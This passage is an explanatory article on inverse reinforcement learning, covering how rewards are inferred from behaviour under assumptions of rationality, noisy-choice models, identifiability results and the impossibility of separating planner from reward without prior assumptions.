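# Assumptions of rationality and charity in inverse reinforcement learning

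## How reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of observing how a person, animal or machine acts and inferring goals that would explain those actions. It is part of machine learning and is closely related to work in economics and psychology. Engineers have applied it to helicopter flight, driving and route planning, and some researchers hope to use it to give machines an accurate model of human values.

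The data record a person's actions but not their goals. To infer goals from actions, the observer must assume something about how the two are connected. Most methods assume that the person chooses well, or does so except for random errors. There is often also an unstated assumption that the person's goals are sensible or good. Whether the observer can do without these assumptions depends on how the inference works, which a small example can show.

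### A choice of where to eat

Ana leaves work hungry and stops at a street corner beside a noodle bar. She prefers a café one street further on, but on one evening in five it has no free table, and then she goes home without dinner.

Researchers model such a situation as a *Markov decision process*. It has *states*, the situations Ana can be in (at the corner, at the café door, at home fed, at home hungry), and *actions*, the things she can do in each. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A *reward function*, R, gives each step a number for how much Ana wants it. In this example, a noodle dinner is worth 6, a café dinner 10 and the extra walk −1. A full café and everything after she gets home are worth 0. A *policy*, π, is a rule for what to do in each state, such as "from the corner,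 walk to the café; at the door, ask for a table".

Later rewards usually count for less. The standard model uses exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the noodle bar is worth 6 to Ana as she stands at the corner, and the café is worth −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 6.2. These figures are *expected total rewards*, the discounted sums of all the rewards that follow, averaged over the possible outcomes according to their probabilities. An *optimal* policy always takes an action with the highest expected total, so if Ana is optimal she walks on to the café.

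In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function, and a computer searches for a good policy, often by trial and error.

### The inverse problem and its uses

Now suppose the observer knows the streets and the café's habits, sees Ana walk past the noodle bar, and wants to recover the numbers 6, 10 and −1. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could watch a controller work and recover the costs it minimises. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, and Stuart Russell brought the problem to machine learning in 1998. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), he had in mind models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand.

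Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), stated the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". They named two uses, learning a skill from someone who has it and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Optimality was thus part of the problem from the start, and assuming it turns each observed choice into an inequality. If Ana acts optimally, her walk implies that the café, after the trouble of getting there, is worth at least as much to her as the noodle bar. Any set of reward values that satisfies the inequality fits what the observer saw.

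One reason to infer Ana's reward instead of just copying her policy is that circumstances change. If the café becomes popular and has a table on only 70 per cent of evenings, its worth from the corner drops to −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3, and Ana will stop for noodles. An observer who had copied her old policy would wrongly predict that she keeps walking. Economists know this point from Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift whenever the conditions they face do, so past decisions are a poor guide to the effect of a new economic policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the case of Denmark's tax on new cars, which had varied so little that past data could not show the effect of a cut. Economists instead estimated what car owners wanted and computed how they would respond to untried tax rates.

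A reward function is also a more compact description of behaviour than a policy. A policy for a whole city needs an entry for every corner, while a reward function might need only a few numbers for food and walking. But people can't readily supply those numbers themselves. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade one consideration against another. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

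The remaining reason to infer Ana's reward is that a machine might then do better than she does. A machine that copies Ana repeats her mistakes, while one that knows what she wants can look for a better way to get it. This use fits awkwardly with the definition of 2000, which treats every act as optimal, because a machine can only improve on Ana if she sometimes falls short of what she wants.

Whether the inferred reward function must be true also depends on its purpose. If the aim is imitation, a false reward function is good enough as long as it produces the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with learning what a person really prefers, where a false reward function is a failure even if it fits the person's behaviour.

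### Planner and reward

Something has to stand between wanting and doing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call it the *planner*, p: a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. In symbols,

p(R) = π.

The planner includes all of the person's skill and foresight, as well as their forgetfulness, false beliefs and biases. An optimal planner is one of many possible planners. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is compatible with a policy if the planner p, applied to the reward function R, produces that policy.

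Ana's colleague Ben stands at the same corner every evening and always eats at the noodle bar. Perhaps he plans perfectly and prefers noodles. Perhaps he has the same tastes as Ana but looks only one step ahead, so he compares a dinner worth 6 with a walk worth −1 and doesn't consider the café the walk leads to. Or he might share her tastes and plan well, but wrongly believe that the café is always full. All three explanations fit his behaviour every evening, but they call for different help. A friend who accepts the first would bring Ben noodles, and one who accepts either of the others would book him a table at the café.

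The observer has one equation with two unknowns, the planner p and the reward R. The usual approach is to fix p beforehand and solve for R. This fixed planner is the *behavioural model*, and in most work it is either the optimal planner or a noisy version, called Boltzmann-rational, that takes better actions more often than worse ones. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot single out the right pair of planner and reward, and they see the choice of planner as an assumption that the observer has to supply.

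### What stays ambiguous when the person chooses perfectly

Even when the planner is fixed correctly, more than one reward function will fit. Some of this ambiguity is only a matter of notation. Multiplying all of Ana's rewards by 100 does not change her behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. Adding a constant to every step also leaves her behaviour unchanged, provided the steps after she gets home are included. An extra 5 per step raises the value of both restaurants by 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, to 56 for the noodles and 56.2 for the café. If the process stopped with the meal, subtracting 1 from every step would penalise the longer route twice, and the café would fall to 4.3, below the noodles at 5. Amin and Singh therefore treat the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and the rewards 0, 1/3,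 2/3, 1 as the same reward function in different units.

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, in any number of environments, because every action is optimal for someone who wants nothing. The data therefore cannot rule out this implausible explanation, so researchers exclude it on other grounds. Amin and Singh exclude it by definition. Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb that favours the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

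*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving. After discounting, these cancel, so the total reward along any path changes only by the potential of the starting state, and policies compare as they did before. If the café door has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has 0, the reward for the walk becomes −1 + 9 = 8, the reward for a café dinner becomes 10 − 10 = 0, and the reward for getting turned away becomes −10. Under these rewards, Ana likes the walk and gets nothing from the food, but she behaves exactly as she did under the original ones.

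A different ambiguity arises when the observer sees too few environments. As long as the café has a table four evenings in five, only the average reward at the door, which is 8, affects Ana's choice. The observer cannot tell whether she values dinner at 10 and being turned away at 0, or values trying the door at 8 whether or not she eats.

The table compares these two alternatives with Ana's real reward function. For each, it shows how much the café is worth from the corner and which choice follows. The noodle bar is worth 6 in all three.

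| Reward function | As observed | Table free on 70% of evenings | Discount factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own: walk −1, dinner 10, turned away 0 | 6.2, café | 5.3, noodles | 5.4, noodles |
| Enjoys the walk: walk 8, dinner 0, turned away −10 | 6.2, café | 5.3, noodles | 6.4, café |
| Enjoys trying the door: walk −1, dinner 8, turned away 8 | 6.2, café | 6.2, café | 5.4, noodles |

All three reward functions recommend the same behaviour in the setting where the observer learned them, but each incorrect one leads to mistakes under one of the changes. Skalse and Abate proved that this holds in general. If the person chooses as the usual noisy-planner models assume, the inferred reward function ranks all policies correctly in the original environment. If the person chooses optimally without noise, the observer can identify the best policies but usually cannot rank the rest. Neither guarantee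 survives a change in the transitions or the discount factor, however small, because some of the reward functions that fit the behaviour are then as far apart as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning because its main claimed advantage is that reward carries over to new situations.

More varied observation helps. Amin and Singh attach rewards to states alone and let the observer choose the environments. They show that a small number of well-chosen ones, growing only logarithmically, pins down an optimal agent's reward function as far as anything could, up to units and a constant. Cao and colleagues studied an agent whose choices contain some randomness, and found that for a given policy π the candidate reward functions are exactly those of the form

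R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where λ is the amount of randomness, T gives the transition probabilities, the sum runs over next states, and v, the worth of each state to the agent, can be anything at all. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers and leaves n free. What the observer sees is a blend of how much the agent likes an action now and how much it likes where the action leads. Watching the same reward function at work under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, separates them and leaves only a constant undetermined.

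That result assumes that reward depends only on the state and the action. If reward can also depend on the outcome, as with Ana at the café door, potential shaping stays undetectable however the transitions change, and only a change in discounting reveals it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the single-environment result beyond finite sets of states and actions. Reward is still determined only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to the rewards for events that never happen.

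So if an agent chooses perfectly, any remaining ambiguity about its reward is either a difference of unit, harmless until conditions change, or resolvable in principle by observing the agent under more conditions. This assumes that the observer knows the agent's planner.

### Discounting that reverses

People's treatment of time is a good example of a planner that may not be the assumed one. Under *hyperbolic discounting* a reward r at a delay of d days has the present value

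r/(1 + kd),

where k sets how steeply value falls. Take k = 0.2 per day. A hundred dollars now is worth 100, and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, so the person takes the hundred. Push both offers back by thirty days and the order flips: 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 100/7 = 14.3, and 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3. The person prefers to wait, until the thirty days have passed and the choice is again between now and tomorrow.

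Exponential discounting never produces this reversal. The later offer is always worth 1.1γ times the earlier one, whether the pair is a day off or a year, so the preference between them never changes. No other form of discounting has this consistency, a result that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, credit to work going back to 1955. They illustrate the reversal with a person deciding whether to exercise at a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the benefit afterwards 30, with one step between each and k = 1 per step. From home, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. At the gym, what remains is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising.

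An observer who sees someone pay for a gym membership and leave without exercising can explain the behaviour in two ways. The person may want to be fit but fail to follow through, which is a fault in the planner. Or the person may like being a member and dislike exercise, in which case the behaviour follows from the reward function and there is no mistake. Economists and psychologists have good evidence that hyperbolic discount curves describe people better than exponential ones, but both explanations fit what this person did that evening. To choose between them, the observer may have to assume that people choose well, or at least know how they choose badly. It is a further question whether the observer must also assume that what people want is sensible or good.

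## What it means to assume that a person is rational

Most work in inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person chooses optimally, is Boltzmann-rational, or follows a rule called *maximum causal entropy*. These three behavioural models differ mainly in how they account for mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2023) define all three in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and add that the true relationship between people's preferences and their actions is far more complex than any of them.

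The definitions also use Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing optimally afterwards. At the street corner, Ana's Q is 6.2 for walking on to the café and 6 for going to the noodle bar.

### Perfect choice

Suppose Ana walks to the café every evening for a month, then goes to the noodle bar once because she is distracted. An optimal person only takes actions with the highest Q, and so would never do this under Ana's real reward function. An observer who assumes Ana is optimal must therefore reject that reward function, however often she later goes to the café. The only reward functions left are those that make the café and the noodle bar equally good, including the one that is zero everywhere. If Ana eventually tries every action in every state, the observer must conclude that nothing she does makes any difference to her.

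In 2006, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich refined the widest-margin rule from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by requiring a larger margin over policies that differ more from what the person did. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that often no single reward function makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. This can happen because the person is imperfect or because the observer's description of the world leaves out something the person cares about.

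Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's performance without having to find the true reward function. They described behaviour by its *features*, measurable quantities such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assumed that reward is a weighted sum of them. A learner whose average feature totals equal the expert's then earns the same reward on average, whatever the weights are. But if the expert makes mistakes, there may be no single optimal policy with the same totals. The learner then has to alternate between several policies, and the method has no rule for choosing among the many mixtures that match the expert's totals.

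### Noisy choice

The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes by giving every action some chance:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in the state. Statisticians know this formula as the multinomial logit and machine-learning researchers as the *softmax*. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call β the rationality constant. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person's choices approach optimal ones.

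With only two actions, all that matters is the gap Δ between their values. The person takes the better one with probability

1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

With β = 1 and a gap of 1, the probability of choosing the better option is 73 per cent. It is 55 per cent with Ana's gap of 0.2 and over 99 per cent with a gap of 5. So the model predicts that people often make mistakes that lose little reward and rarely make mistakes that lose a lot. It gives every mistake some probability, so one distracted evening lowers the probability of the true reward function a little but can't reduce it to zero.

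The observer uses the formula to infer βΔ from Ana's choices. If she chooses the café on eight evenings out of ten, the odds are four to one, and the best estimate of βΔ is ln 4 = 1.39. That estimate fits β = 1 and a gap of 1.39. It equally fits β = 0.1 and a gap of 13.9, which describes a careless person with a strong preference, or β = 10 and a gap of 0.139, which describes a careful person with a weak preference. Observing more evenings at the same corner would make the estimate of βΔ more precise but would never separate β from the gap.

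Observing a different choice helps to some extent. Suppose Ana also picks noodles over a sandwich nine times out of ten. If her β is the same in both choices, the second gap is ln 9/ln 4 = 1.6 times as large as the first, and the observer knows her preferences up to a choice of unit. But if she chooses between restaurants when she is tired and between noodles and sandwiches when she is fresh, her β differs and the observer can't calculate this ratio from her choices alone. Researchers often avoid the question by setting β by hand and using the same value for every choice.

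Noise in a person's choices can make inference easier as well as harder. An optimal Ana would go to the café every evening whether it was better by 0.2 or by 20, so her choices would show only which restaurant she prefers. If she is Boltzmann-rational, her choices also show how much she prefers it, because how often she eats noodles instead depends on the gap. Chan and colleagues proved that, when the observer has the right model of the person, Boltzmann-rational behaviour can reveal arbitrarily more about reward than optimal behaviour does.

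Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir brought the formula into inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Their observer starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities with every action, by Bayes' rule. They also found that Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule has a Bayesian equivalent. According to Rawat and Rust, the rule picks the reward function that an observer would find most probable if they expected most rewards to be zero. Using the rule therefore means assuming something about what people want as well as about how they choose.

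### Maximum causal entropy

A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes now, but oddly, their Q values are calculated as if they will make none later. Ziebart and colleagues show the effect with three routes from A to B that have the same reward. At the first junction, one road leads straight to B and the other leads to a fork with two roads to B. A Boltzmann-rational driver takes each road at the first junction half of the time, so the direct route gets 50 per cent of the trips and the other two get 25 per cent each. The probability of a route therefore depends on where the junctions are, even when the rewards are equal.

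The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. *Entropy* measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. For a policy in a given state it is

H(π(s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which is zero if the person always does the same thing and highest if every action is equally likely. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the method. The observer considers all policies with the same average feature totals as the person's, as Abbeel and Ng did, and picks the one with the highest entropy. This settles which of the many matching policies to use.

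The resulting policy is again a softmax, but the Q values in it are different. Where the Boltzmann model values a future state at the Q of its best action, the maximum-entropy model values it at log Σ exp(Q), which is always at least as high. Two equally good roads at the fork add ln 2 = 0.69 to its value. That doubles the odds of turning towards the fork, so two-thirds of the trips go that way and each route gets a third. An equivalent description is that the person maximises the discounted sum of

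R + αH,

where α sets how much randomness is worth and does the same work as 1/β.

The word "causal" means that the entropy covers only the person's own choices, given what they know when they make them. Without this restriction, a model with α = 1 would add about 0.5, before discounting, to the value of Ana's café just because nobody can predict whether it has a table, and that is more than the café's real lead over the noodle bar. The 2008 method had this bias towards risky actions wherever outcomes are uncertain, and the causal version of 2010 removed it.

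The first large test used driving routes, where actions have nearly certain outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, fitted several models to a fifth of the trips and tried to predict the other 7,403. A prediction counted as a match if it agreed with at least 90 per cent of the route by distance. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route produced matches for 43 per cent of the trips, compared with 47 per cent for a maximum-margin method, 50 for the Boltzmann model and 53 for maximum entropy. Models that allow for mistakes did better, but even the best failed to match nearly half of the trips.

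The method is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents and justifies it as "choosing the least biased explanation of the data". This is fair in a statistical sense, because the method assumes no pattern in the behaviour beyond the feature totals. But the policy must reproduce those totals, and the weights that make it do so become the reward function. Anything the person does much more often than chance would predict therefore gets a high weight, whatever the reason.

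### Why noise cannot absorb a habit

Suppose someone wants to quit smoking but smokes on each of 20 days. An observer compares two hypotheses, that this person prefers smoking by 1 unit of reward or that they prefer quitting by 1 unit. The observer initially considers both equally likely, treats each day as a separate choice, and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

The chance that the person smokes on a given day is 73 per cent if they prefer smoking and 27 per cent if they prefer quitting. The ratio of the two is e, or about 2.72, so each day of smoking multiplies the odds in favour of "prefers smoking" by e. After 20 days of smoking, the odds are e^20, or about 485 million to one, and the observer is wrongly almost certain that the person prefers smoking.

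Starting out sceptical or assuming a less reliable person does not help for long. An observer who began at a million to one in favour of "prefers quitting" would still end at 485 to one against it. With β = 0.1, the odds against it are only about seven to one after 20 days, but they reach the same 485 million to one after 200 days. An observer who estimates β from the data does even worse, because an unbroken run of the same choice makes the person look very reliable.

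The noise in these models is independent from one day to the next, so it averages out. Each smoke-free day would divide the odds that the person prefers smoking by e, and ten smoking days and ten smoke-free days would leave the observer undecided. If a person falls short of what they want in the same direction every time, the errors don't cancel, and the model can attribute the pattern only to the reward function. Using simulated people, Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematic bias as noise can be worse than making no inference.

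The person might also throw away their cigarettes in the evening so as not to smoke the next day. Neither noisy model can represent this motive. In the Boltzmann model, the value of tomorrow is the value of its best action, and in the maximum-entropy model it is at least that high, so an extra option never makes tomorrow worse in either model. An observer using either model would have to conclude that the person dislikes having cigarettes in the house.

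The same arithmetic applies to the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. People compare two answers to a question, and the reward model learns a score r for each answer such that the probability of preferring the first is

1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1. Occasional clicks on the wrong answer cancel out over many comparisons, but if people regularly prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model learns to reward confidence as if that were what they wanted.

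### The same formula in economics

Economists derived the softmax from the opposite assumption, that people make no mistakes. They have long inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach called *revealed preference*. The branch that studies sequences of decisions is called *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust, who compare this branch with inverse reinforcement learning, trace its formula to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on single choices and Rust's 1987 extension to sequences.

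The economists' problem was that an optimal person in a given state always does the same thing, while real people in what looks like the same state do different things. Their solution was to suppose that the person sees something the analyst does not. On a particular evening, Ana might have a cold and want soup, or know that a friend is at the noodle bar. Each action a then has a reward of

r(s, a) + ε(a),

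where ε(a) is known to Ana but hidden from the analyst and varies from evening to evening. She always takes the action with the highest total. If the hidden terms are independent and follow a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, known as the Gumbel distribution, the analyst will see her choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where σ measures how much the hidden terms vary. This is a softmax with β = 1/σ. Its Q values are those of the maximum-entropy model, so the two fit any record of choices equally well.

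The two interpretations can lead to opposite advice, however. Suppose that the café is worth 1 and the noodle bar 0, with σ = 1, and that Ana goes to the café on 73 per cent of evenings. An assistant considers booking her a table there every night. If the noodle dinners are mistakes, she now gets 0.73 on average, and the bookings would raise this to 1. If she has hidden reasons, she already gets ln(1 + e) = 1.31 on average, because she goes for noodles only on evenings when she would rather have them. The bookings would lower this by 0.31, to 1.

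The maximum-entropy objective can also be read literally, as describing someone who likes variety for its own sake. If Ana is like this, she also gets 1.31, with 0.73 from dinner and 0.58 from the randomness of her choices. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention a more plausible account by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which finding out which option is better takes effort, and someone who puts in the right amount of effort ends up choosing by the softmax formula. On this account Ana's noodle dinners are sometimes mistakes, but avoiding them would take more effort than it is worth. An assistant who already knew which restaurant was better that night could help her. Matějka and McKay's result covers single choices, though, and extending it to sequences requires a model of how the person learns.

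Machine-learning researchers usually treat the randomness as error, but Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, allow that the person may have information the observer lacks or may choose at random. The formula is the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell them apart by counting choices, but might by recording more of what the person knows. If Ana's noodle dinners turn out to be on the evenings when her friend is there, they were probably not mistakes.

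The economic reading does no better with the smoker. Its standard form assumes that the hidden terms are independent over time, which Rawat and Rust call a restrictive assumption that economists make to keep the computation manageable. A craving that returns every day is not independent, so the analyst would count it as part of the reward r. The analyst would again conclude that this person prefers to smoke, and this time the model has no error term that could explain the smoking instead.

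Economists usually also assume *rational expectations*, which means that the probabilities a person assigns to events are the true ones. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly makes the same assumption by giving the planner the real transition function. Ana's colleague Ben wrongly believes that the café is always full, so he violates this assumption even if he chooses perfectly given his beliefs. An analyst who makes the assumption will conclude that he prefers noodles. Calling someone rational in these models therefore involves at least two claims, that they choose well given their beliefs and that their beliefs are true.

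### Why the model works for routes

The approximately rational model has worked well in practice on tasks that suit it, most clearly in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) measured route quality by how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 43 to 50 per cent, a relative gain of 16 per cent over a system that picked the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For two-wheelers such as mopeds, in a smaller set of test cities, the relative gain was 24 per cent.

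The planner combines the models described above. For the next ten road segments, the simulated traveller chooses noisily among all the possible paths, as in the maximum-entropy model. After that, the traveller follows the best route to the destination. The older models are special cases of this planner. With no noisy steps it is a maximum-margin method, with one it is the Boltzmann model, and with no limit on them it is maximum entropy. The average drive in the data has about 100 segments over 9.7 kilometres, so ten segments cover roughly one kilometre.

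The planner with a ten-step horizon was the most accurate and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan more like this, considering all the nearby paths and approximating the rest. The evidence for this is thin, because with the richest reward function the ten-step planner matched 50.3 per cent of drives in the test cities, against 50.1 for maximum entropy and 49.9 for the Boltzmann model. The reward function made far more difference. With a simple weighted sum of road features as the reward, the same ten-step planner matched only 45.5 per cent.

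Most of the model's 360 million parameters are separate rewards for individual stretches of road, and some of these rewards don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model accounted for this by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward. The reward function compensated for an error in the map, and it could compensate for mistakes in drivers' thinking in the same way.

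Several features of route choice make this tolerable. The destination is known, so the traveller's main goal is clear. A turn nearly always leads where the map shows. People drive the same roads repeatedly and quickly learn which routes are slow, and many of their remaining mistakes, such as missed turnings, are not systematic. The researchers also removed trips with loops and unusually long trips, which probably took out some of the worst choices. The trips come from people who had navigation switched on, so many of them were presumably following a route that Google Maps had chosen.

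The measure of success matters too. Rawat and Rust say that a similar study of taxis in Shanghai succeeded because outcomes on a road network are predictable and because the study aimed to match observed routes, not to predict behaviour under new conditions. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that don't reflect travellers' real preferences. If drivers across a city avoid a fast road because they wrongly believe it is slow, the model becomes more accurate by giving that road a low reward, and people who follow its recommendations keep taking a slower route.

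## Whether reward can be inferred with no assumption about rationality

Each behavioural model so far assumes a connection between what people choose and what they want, and that assumption could be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't avoid this risk by assuming nothing about the connection and inferring the planner and the reward function together, however much data we have. A single decision is enough to show why.

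### A doughnut or a salad

Clara's office canteen offers a doughnut and a salad, and she takes the doughnut. This world has one state and two actions, and at least three explanations fit her choice.

| Planner | Reward for doughnut | Reward for salad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | −1 | Doughnut |
| Minimiser: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 1 | Doughnut |
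| Habit: takes the doughnut whatever the rewards are | Anything | Anything | Doughnut |

If Clara is a maximiser, she likes doughnuts. If she is a minimiser, she hates them, and if she acts from habit, her choice is no evidence of her tastes. Watching her for a year would not help, because all three explanations predict a doughnut every day. A new menu would not help either, because the observer could find some rewards that would lead a maximiser to make her choice and others that would lead a minimiser to make it, whatever she chose. This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity about an optimal person's reward function, most of which the observer can remove by watching the person in more environments.

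Most people would dismiss the minimiser as absurd because of what they already believe about people. Suppose the observer thinks Clara is equally likely to love or hate doughnuts, and gives the maximiser a probability of 0.9 and the other two planners 0.05 each. If she loves doughnuts, the maximiser and the habit both lead her to choose one, so the chance of that choice is 0.95. If she hates them, only the minimiser and the habit do, and the chance is 0.10. After seeing her choose a doughnut, the observer should therefore think she is 9.5 times as likely to love doughnuts as to hate them. If the observer had given the maximiser and the minimiser equal probabilities, the odds would have stayed even. Seeing her choose more doughnuts would not change the odds in either case, because every explanation consistent with her first choice predicts the later ones with certainty.

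Armstrong and Mindermann write the general version as

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The left-hand side is what an observer needs in order to learn about R from behaviour, and it has no value until the observer supplies P(p), a probability for each planner. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

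### The theorem and what ignorance costs

The observer in the theorem has all the behavioural data there could be. They know the environment and the person's entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Policies are deterministic, which matters little because a state can include the person's whole history. The planner can be anything, however strange. The theorem has two parts:

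- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. The first part follows from taking p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, as Clara's habit does. The second part only restates what it means for p to be able to produce π. So behaviour never rules out a reward function, and it rules out a planner only if that planner could not have produced the behaviour.

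Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier described the same difficulty informally as the "easy goal inference problem". He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer's task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". Christiano called the problem easy because he had removed every practical obstacle, but he still considered it wide open. Better prediction does not solve it, because a machine that is to do better than Clara has to know which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore called the model of her errors "the main affair". He did not prove that behaviour alone cannot supply such a model, but the theorem does.

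*Regret*, the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one, measures the harm of not knowing the reward function. Suppose a machine orders Clara's lunch and picks the doughnut with probability q. If she loves doughnuts, the expected regret is 2(1 − q), and if she hates them it is 2q. These add up to 2, so one of them is at least 1, and the maximum possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin minimizes the worst-case expected regret, but that is still 1, half the maximum.

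Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that the same holds in general. They were studying machines that learn from a reward signal which may be wrong in unknown ways, and their proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Any policy earns opposite totals under R and −R. Its regrets under the two therefore add up to the gap between the best and the worst totals available under R, and at least one of them is half of that gap or more. Applying this to the R with the widest gap gives

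max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where the maximum on the left is over reward functions and the one on the right is over both policies and reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann carried the bound over by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted version of optimal behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a later version in which the candidates need not include every possible reward function. In its simplest case there are two states and two candidates, each of which values only one of the states. The best a policy can do is alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value under either candidate.

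The bound applies to the worst case. A machine could do much better on average given good reasons to treat some reward functions as more likely than others, but by the theorem those reasons can't come from behaviour alone.

### Why simple explanations do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that preferring simple explanations of behaviour does not solve this problem for planners and rewards. That remedy usually works for similar results in the theory of learning, which are common and rarely prevent learning. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists deal with this by preferring simple ones.

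They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. An observer who follows Occam's razor would look for the planner-reward pair with the shortest program among those that fit the person's behaviour.

Suppose Clara takes the doughnut from Monday to Thursday and the salad on Friday. A friend might explain that she wants to eat healthily, usually gives in to temptation, and holds out on Fridays because her sister joins her for lunch. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs that also fit:

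- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** Clara wants nothing, and her planner carries out her policy regardless.
- **Greedy planner, reward for following the policy.** Every action she actually takes has a reward of 1 and every other action has 0. Her planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so she never makes a mistake.
- **Anti-greedy planner, penalty for following the policy.** Every action she takes has a reward of −1 and every other action has 0. Her planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so everything she does is a mistake.

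None of these rewards would be useful to a machine built to help Clara. With zero reward, it would have no reason to do anything. With a reward for following the policy, it would leave her lunches as they are, and with a penalty for following it, it would replace every one of them, including the Friday salad.

The proof that these pairs are nearly as simple as possible starts from the simplest pair that fits Clara's policy. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a short addition turns the program for the pair into a program for the policy. Another short addition turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for example by attaching a reward of zero. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest pair by at most a constant c, which does not grow with the complexity of the person. If the shortest explanation of a person takes a billion bits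 and c is a few hundred, the degenerate pairs are almost as short as possible.

A similar trick reverses the goals in any explanation. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

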